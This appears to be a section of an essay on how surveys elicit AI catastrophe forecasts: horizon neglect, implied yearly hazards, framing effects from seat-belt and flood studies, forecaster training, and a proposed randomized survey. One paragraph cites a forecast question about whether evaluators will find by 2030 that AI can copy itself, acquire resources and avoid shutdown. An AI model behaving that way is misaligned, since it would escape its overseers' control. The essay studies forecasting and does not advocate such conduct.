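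Another test is to ask what forecast the person expects to give in future. One of the least worried sceptics did something similar, estimating that events over the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised that their current forecast must be too low and decided to raise it tenfold. By the same reasoning, someone who expects to repeat "10% within a decade" every ten years for as long as humanity survives is already committed to 27% for 30 years and 65% for a century.

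### Can anyone score an undated estimate?

Forecasters usually learn from being wrong, but they cannot do so with an estimate that has no date. If someone puts 10% on AI ever ending humanity, no number of safe years can show that it never will.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in AI Impacts' survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questionnaire's scenarios were unclear about what the AI would be able to do and when, and said such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out.

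Grace's reply is a good defence of asking the question. A survey can record what researchers believe even if nobody can check whether they are right, and undated answers show that many of them don't dismiss the danger. But comparing AI with other risks over the next 20 years, or deciding how quickly to act, requires a yearly hazard, and an undated 10% is compatible with almost any near-term hazard.

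The tournament's forecasts for 2030 show that adding a date makes an estimate only slightly easier to score. If one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in every decade and another gives 0.1%, even ten decades without a catastrophe would favour the second by a factor of less than three. Most of today's forecasters won't live to see the result of a forecast for 2100. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helps lead the institute's forecasting work, cautions that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of this kind.

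To avoid the long wait, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would happen or fail to happen by 2030 and would change the participants' estimates for 2100. The question that most narrowed the gap between the two groups was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

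If no such finding came by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate for 2100 from 25% to about 23%. If one did come, the median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it came would remove, on average, only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. Events this decade can therefore test part of the reasoning behind a long-range estimate, but on the participants' own figures, most of the disagreement about 2100 would remain.

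## Ways of asking that make the horizon count

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so survey designers have to address neglect of the time horizon while respondents are still answering. The easiest way is to ask about several horizons, such as 10, 30 and 100 years, on one page, so that respondents can compare their answers before submitting them.

The evidence for showing several dates together is indirect. Superforecasters who saw three dates together in 2022 gave much higher probabilities for the later ones. In the Assad experiment, ordinary forecasters who each saw only one period gave nearly the same probabilities for three months as for six. But these were different people answering different questions, so the layout may explain only part of the difference.

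Asking about several dates together encourages rising numbers and can also anchor later answers to the first. A survey can measure this anchoring by starting half of its respondents with the nearest date and half with the most distant. If the first group gives 3% for 100 years and the second gives 8%, the order is affecting the answers. The choice of dates also gives respondents a hint. Those who see 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that the designers expect something to happen within 50, while those who see 100, 500 and 1,000 years may spread the same risk over a millennium.

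### One period at a time

A survey can also divide the future into periods and ask about each one on the assumption that no catastrophe has happened before it starts. It might ask for the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 10 years, then in the 20 years after that, then in the following 70. The cumulative probability over all three periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × (1 − q3)

Here q1, q2 and q3 are the respondent's answers for the three periods. Answers of 3%, 4% and 2% give a cumulative probability of 3% within 10 years, 6.9% within 30 and 8.7% within 100.

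Respondents don't have to compound probabilities, and the total probability can never fall as the horizon grows. They also have to consider the later decades separately, instead of adding a little to an earlier answer.

However, the arithmetic can hide the neglect of time horizons that it was supposed to prevent. Someone who writes 5% for every period without looking at its length ends up with cumulative probabilities of 5%, 9.8% and 14.3%, which look sensible. Designers can catch this by randomly varying the lengths, for example by giving some respondents periods of 10, 20 and 70 years and others periods of 40, 30 and 30. If the answers for a 40-year first period are no higher than those for a 10-year one, respondents are probably ignoring the lengths.

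Splitting the horizon into shorter periods can also inflate the total. Many people won't write less than 1% for a danger they take seriously. Someone who writes 1% for each of ten decades gives a total of 9.6% for the century, compared with 1% if they answer once for the whole century. This may be one reason why the sceptics' medians for three periods in the 2023 project added up to more than their median for the whole thousand years, though the concerned group's sum almost matched its thousand-year figure.

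The assumption that no catastrophe has happened yet is hard to apply properly. Respondents who imagine 2036 as being just like 2026, and forget that ten years without a catastrophe would be evidence of lower risk, will overestimate the later risk.

### Arrival first, risk second

Separating arrival from risk is more natural for people who think the danger comes with advanced AI. Respondents first give the probability that advanced AI arrives within each horizon, then the probability that its arrival leads to catastrophe, and the survey multiplies the two. The horizon affects only the first answer, and many researchers already have an opinion about when advanced AI will arrive. They no longer have to turn a general impression of danger into a figure for a particular year.

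The superforecasters of 2022 and the experts of 2026 both changed their risk figures when they assumed a date for advanced AI, so people can apparently reason about arrival and risk separately. But that doesn't show that multiplying the two probabilities gives a more accurate figure than asking for the overall risk directly.

The method's results depend on the definition of advanced AI and the wording of the arrival question. The method also leaves out catastrophes that don't require advanced AI and those that come long after it arrives, so a survey needs a separate question about each. Researchers should multiply each person's figures together before averaging the products.

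### Showing respondents what their answers imply

A survey can calculate the yearly risk implied by a respondent's answers and ask whether they believe it. This should help people who understand that the length of the horizon matters but can't work out the yearly risk themselves.

Imagine a researcher who answers a survey by giving a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe within 10 years, 6% within 30 and 8% within 100. The next screen shows her that these answers imply a risk of about one in 195 a year for the first decade, one in 1,900 a year for the next two decades, and one in 3,300 a year for the last seven. She doesn't expect the annual risk to fall by 90% after ten years. She had thought of 5% as her number for AI risk and added a little for the later dates.

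The survey's next question is when she expects advanced AI. She gives a 20% probability within 10 years, 60% within 30 and 90% within 100. She thinks a rushed arrival would be more dangerous, so she puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI arrives in the first decade, 10% in the next 20 years and 5% in the 70 years after that. Multiplying these risks by the chance of arrival in each period gives 3, 4 and 1.5 percentage points. If any catastrophe would come soon after arrival, her cumulative probabilities of catastrophe are 3% within 10 years, 7% within 30 and 8.5% within 100.

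The survey's last question is whether AI that arrives safely could cause a catastrophe decades later. She adds two percentage points for this, all after the first 30 years.

| Horizon | First answer | Implied yearly hazard since the previous date | Revised answer | Implied yearly hazard since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.51% | 3% | 0.30% |
| 30 years | 6% | 0.05% | 7% | 0.21% |
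| 100 years | 8% | 0.03% | 10.5% | 0.05% |

Her yearly hazard still falls, but now she can explain why. Most of the fall comes after 30 years, when advanced AI has probably already arrived. Her 100-year figure rose by only 2.5 percentage points, while her 10-year figure fell by two-fifths, so a survey with only the 100-year question would have missed most of the change.

The revised figures are not necessarily closer to the truth, since a person can be consistent and wrong. The screen may also have pushed her toward a steadier hazard than she believes is right, because people tend to assume an answer is wrong when they are asked about it. Survey designers should therefore tell respondents that a falling or rising hazard can be reasonable, and publish both the original and the revised answers.

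### The same risk over one year or several decades

How the screen expresses the risk also matters. A constant risk of one in 195 a year amounts to 40% over a century, but people probably don't find the two figures equally alarming.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, tested the effect of the time horizon using car accidents. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 40,000 trips, or 800 a year for 50 years, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and of at least one disabling injury about 33%. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a newspaper at the University of Oregon, and randomly gave them the figures for either a single trip or 40,000 trips.

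| After seeing the figures | Single trip | 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected their seat-belt use to change (single trip) or increase (40,000 trips) | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The groups had worn seat belts about equally often before the experiment. But besides the different periods, the single-trip group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the other group read that it was "quite important". Some of the gap may therefore be a response to this advice.

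Research on floods provides a better comparison. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) told some participants the risk of flooding in one year and others the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years. A constant 1% annual chance of flooding amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. In two studies, people who read about the longer period perceived more danger. Later high-stakes experiments on protection against rare disasters suggest that the effect lasts when people make such decisions repeatedly.

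One reason may be that people treat very small probabilities as zero. Slovic and colleagues also describe a farm-management game in which players could insure against five hazards. Each policy cost $500, and the average loss was the same for every hazard. 73% of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, a loss that would have taken their farm. Someone who ignores a 0.2% risk may also ignore a 0.05% yearly risk of extinction, although it adds up to about 5% over a century.

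Greater concern doesn't always change behaviour. Waller, Li and colleagues (1983), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages*, tested three seat-belt messages, one of which presented the one-in-three lifetime chance of injury. Participants came to three sessions and made 15 telephone calls to hear their message again. Those who received the seat-belt messages became more likely than other participants to name accidents as a major health problem. But observers who checked whether participants were wearing seat belts as they arrived and left found no effect from any of the messages. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect on seat-belt use.

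No single period is neutral. Someone buying a house for 30 years has good reason to consider the 30-year flood risk, while someone renting for a year needs the one-year figure. For AI, a survey screen that shows only the yearly risk may make the danger seem negligible, and showing only the total for a century may make it seem closer than the respondent believes it is. Showing both makes it harder for respondents to react to one number alone.

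The opposite problem can arise when respondents have to supply the number. Someone asked about the coming year may write 1% because anything lower seems to dismiss the danger, without considering how much 1% a year would add up to over a century.

### What an hour of training can do

The Good Judgment Project tried to improve its forecasters' reasoning through training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports results from four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The project randomly assigned participants to training or no training, and kept returning participants in the same group each year.

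The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from comparison classes and base rates, update on new evidence, average independent estimates, use statistical models where possible, and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice on reviewing past forecasts and choosing which questions to spend effort on, and a section on political leaders, institutions and unexpected events.

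| Tournament | Average Brier score without training | Average Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% to 11% |
| 2012–2013 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–2014 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–2015 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use the original version of the Brier score, in which someone who always says 50% on a yes-or-no question gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. The range for the first tournament reflects two forms of training that worked about equally well.

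The improvement is large for an hour's training, but it doesn't show that training makes people more sensitive to duration. The experiment measured overall accuracy, and Chang and colleagues list scope sensitivity as a topic for future research. Comparison classes might still help indirectly. In the last tournament, trained forecasters who said they had used comparison classes were more accurate than those who reported using none of the principles. But forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and questions with an obvious one may be easier.

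Training for people who answer AI surveys would probably have to address time horizons directly. Chang and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that merely telling people about a bias is the cheapest approach and the least effective, while practice with feedback works better. AI researchers can't get feedback on forecasts of human extinction, but they could practise on past events with known outcomes, such as whether a government fell within one, five or 25 years. They might, however, learn to assume that every risk stays constant from year to year. Training would also change what a survey measures, because trained respondents' answers would no longer reflect what AI researchers ordinarily believe.

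### An experiment to settle the dispute

A survey testing whether AI researchers neglect the horizon when unprompted would have to pose the extinction question before using any of these remedies. It could randomly assign each respondent one of four versions of the same question, covering the next 10 years, the next 30, the next 100 or all time. It would ask everyone when they expect advanced AI only afterward, because asking earlier would prompt them to think about time.

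The next table shows what the answers might be if the all-time mean were 16%, close to the 2023 result. The figures for the case in which danger follows arrival are based on a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives within 20 years, with the same yearly chance of arrival during those 20 years and after them.

| Horizon | Everyone ignores the period | Half ignore it | Nobody ignores it and danger follows arrival |
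|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 years | 16% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| 100 years | 16% | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| All time | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the gap:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the answers, about 23 percentage points in the 2023 survey, and d is the gap between the two means. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If danger follows arrival, comparing 10 years with 100 requires about 70 people per group, and comparing 30 years with 100 about 310. Comparing 100 years with all time, as AI Impacts did, would require about 33,000 per group.

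Allowing for three comparisons requires a stricter significance level, which raises the number of respondents needed per group from 310 to about 420, or nearly 1,700 in total. More than 2,600 people answered the extinction questions in 2023, so a survey of that size would be large enough. It would also have a good chance of detecting the gap between the 10-year and 100-year answers even if half of the respondents ignored the horizon. Answers may vary less for shorter horizons, which would make the comparisons more precise.

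Another way to test whether respondents consider the horizon is to ask when they expect advanced AI. If they do consider it, people in the 10-year group who expect advanced AI within the decade should give much higher probabilities than those who expect it later. In the all-time group, the expected date should matter far less. People who are impressed by AI may give early dates and high risks whatever the question, but that would affect every group, so it shouldn't explain a stronger link between early dates and high risks in the 10-year group.

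After that, respondents could see the other three horizons and revise their first answer. Large revisions would suggest that they hadn't considered the period at first.

Equal averages for 10 and 100 years could still be reasonable if nearly all respondents expected advanced AI, and all of its danger, within a decade. So the clearest comparison would be among respondents who expect advanced AI to take more than ten years, as long as the horizon in the extinction question did not affect when people said it would arrive.
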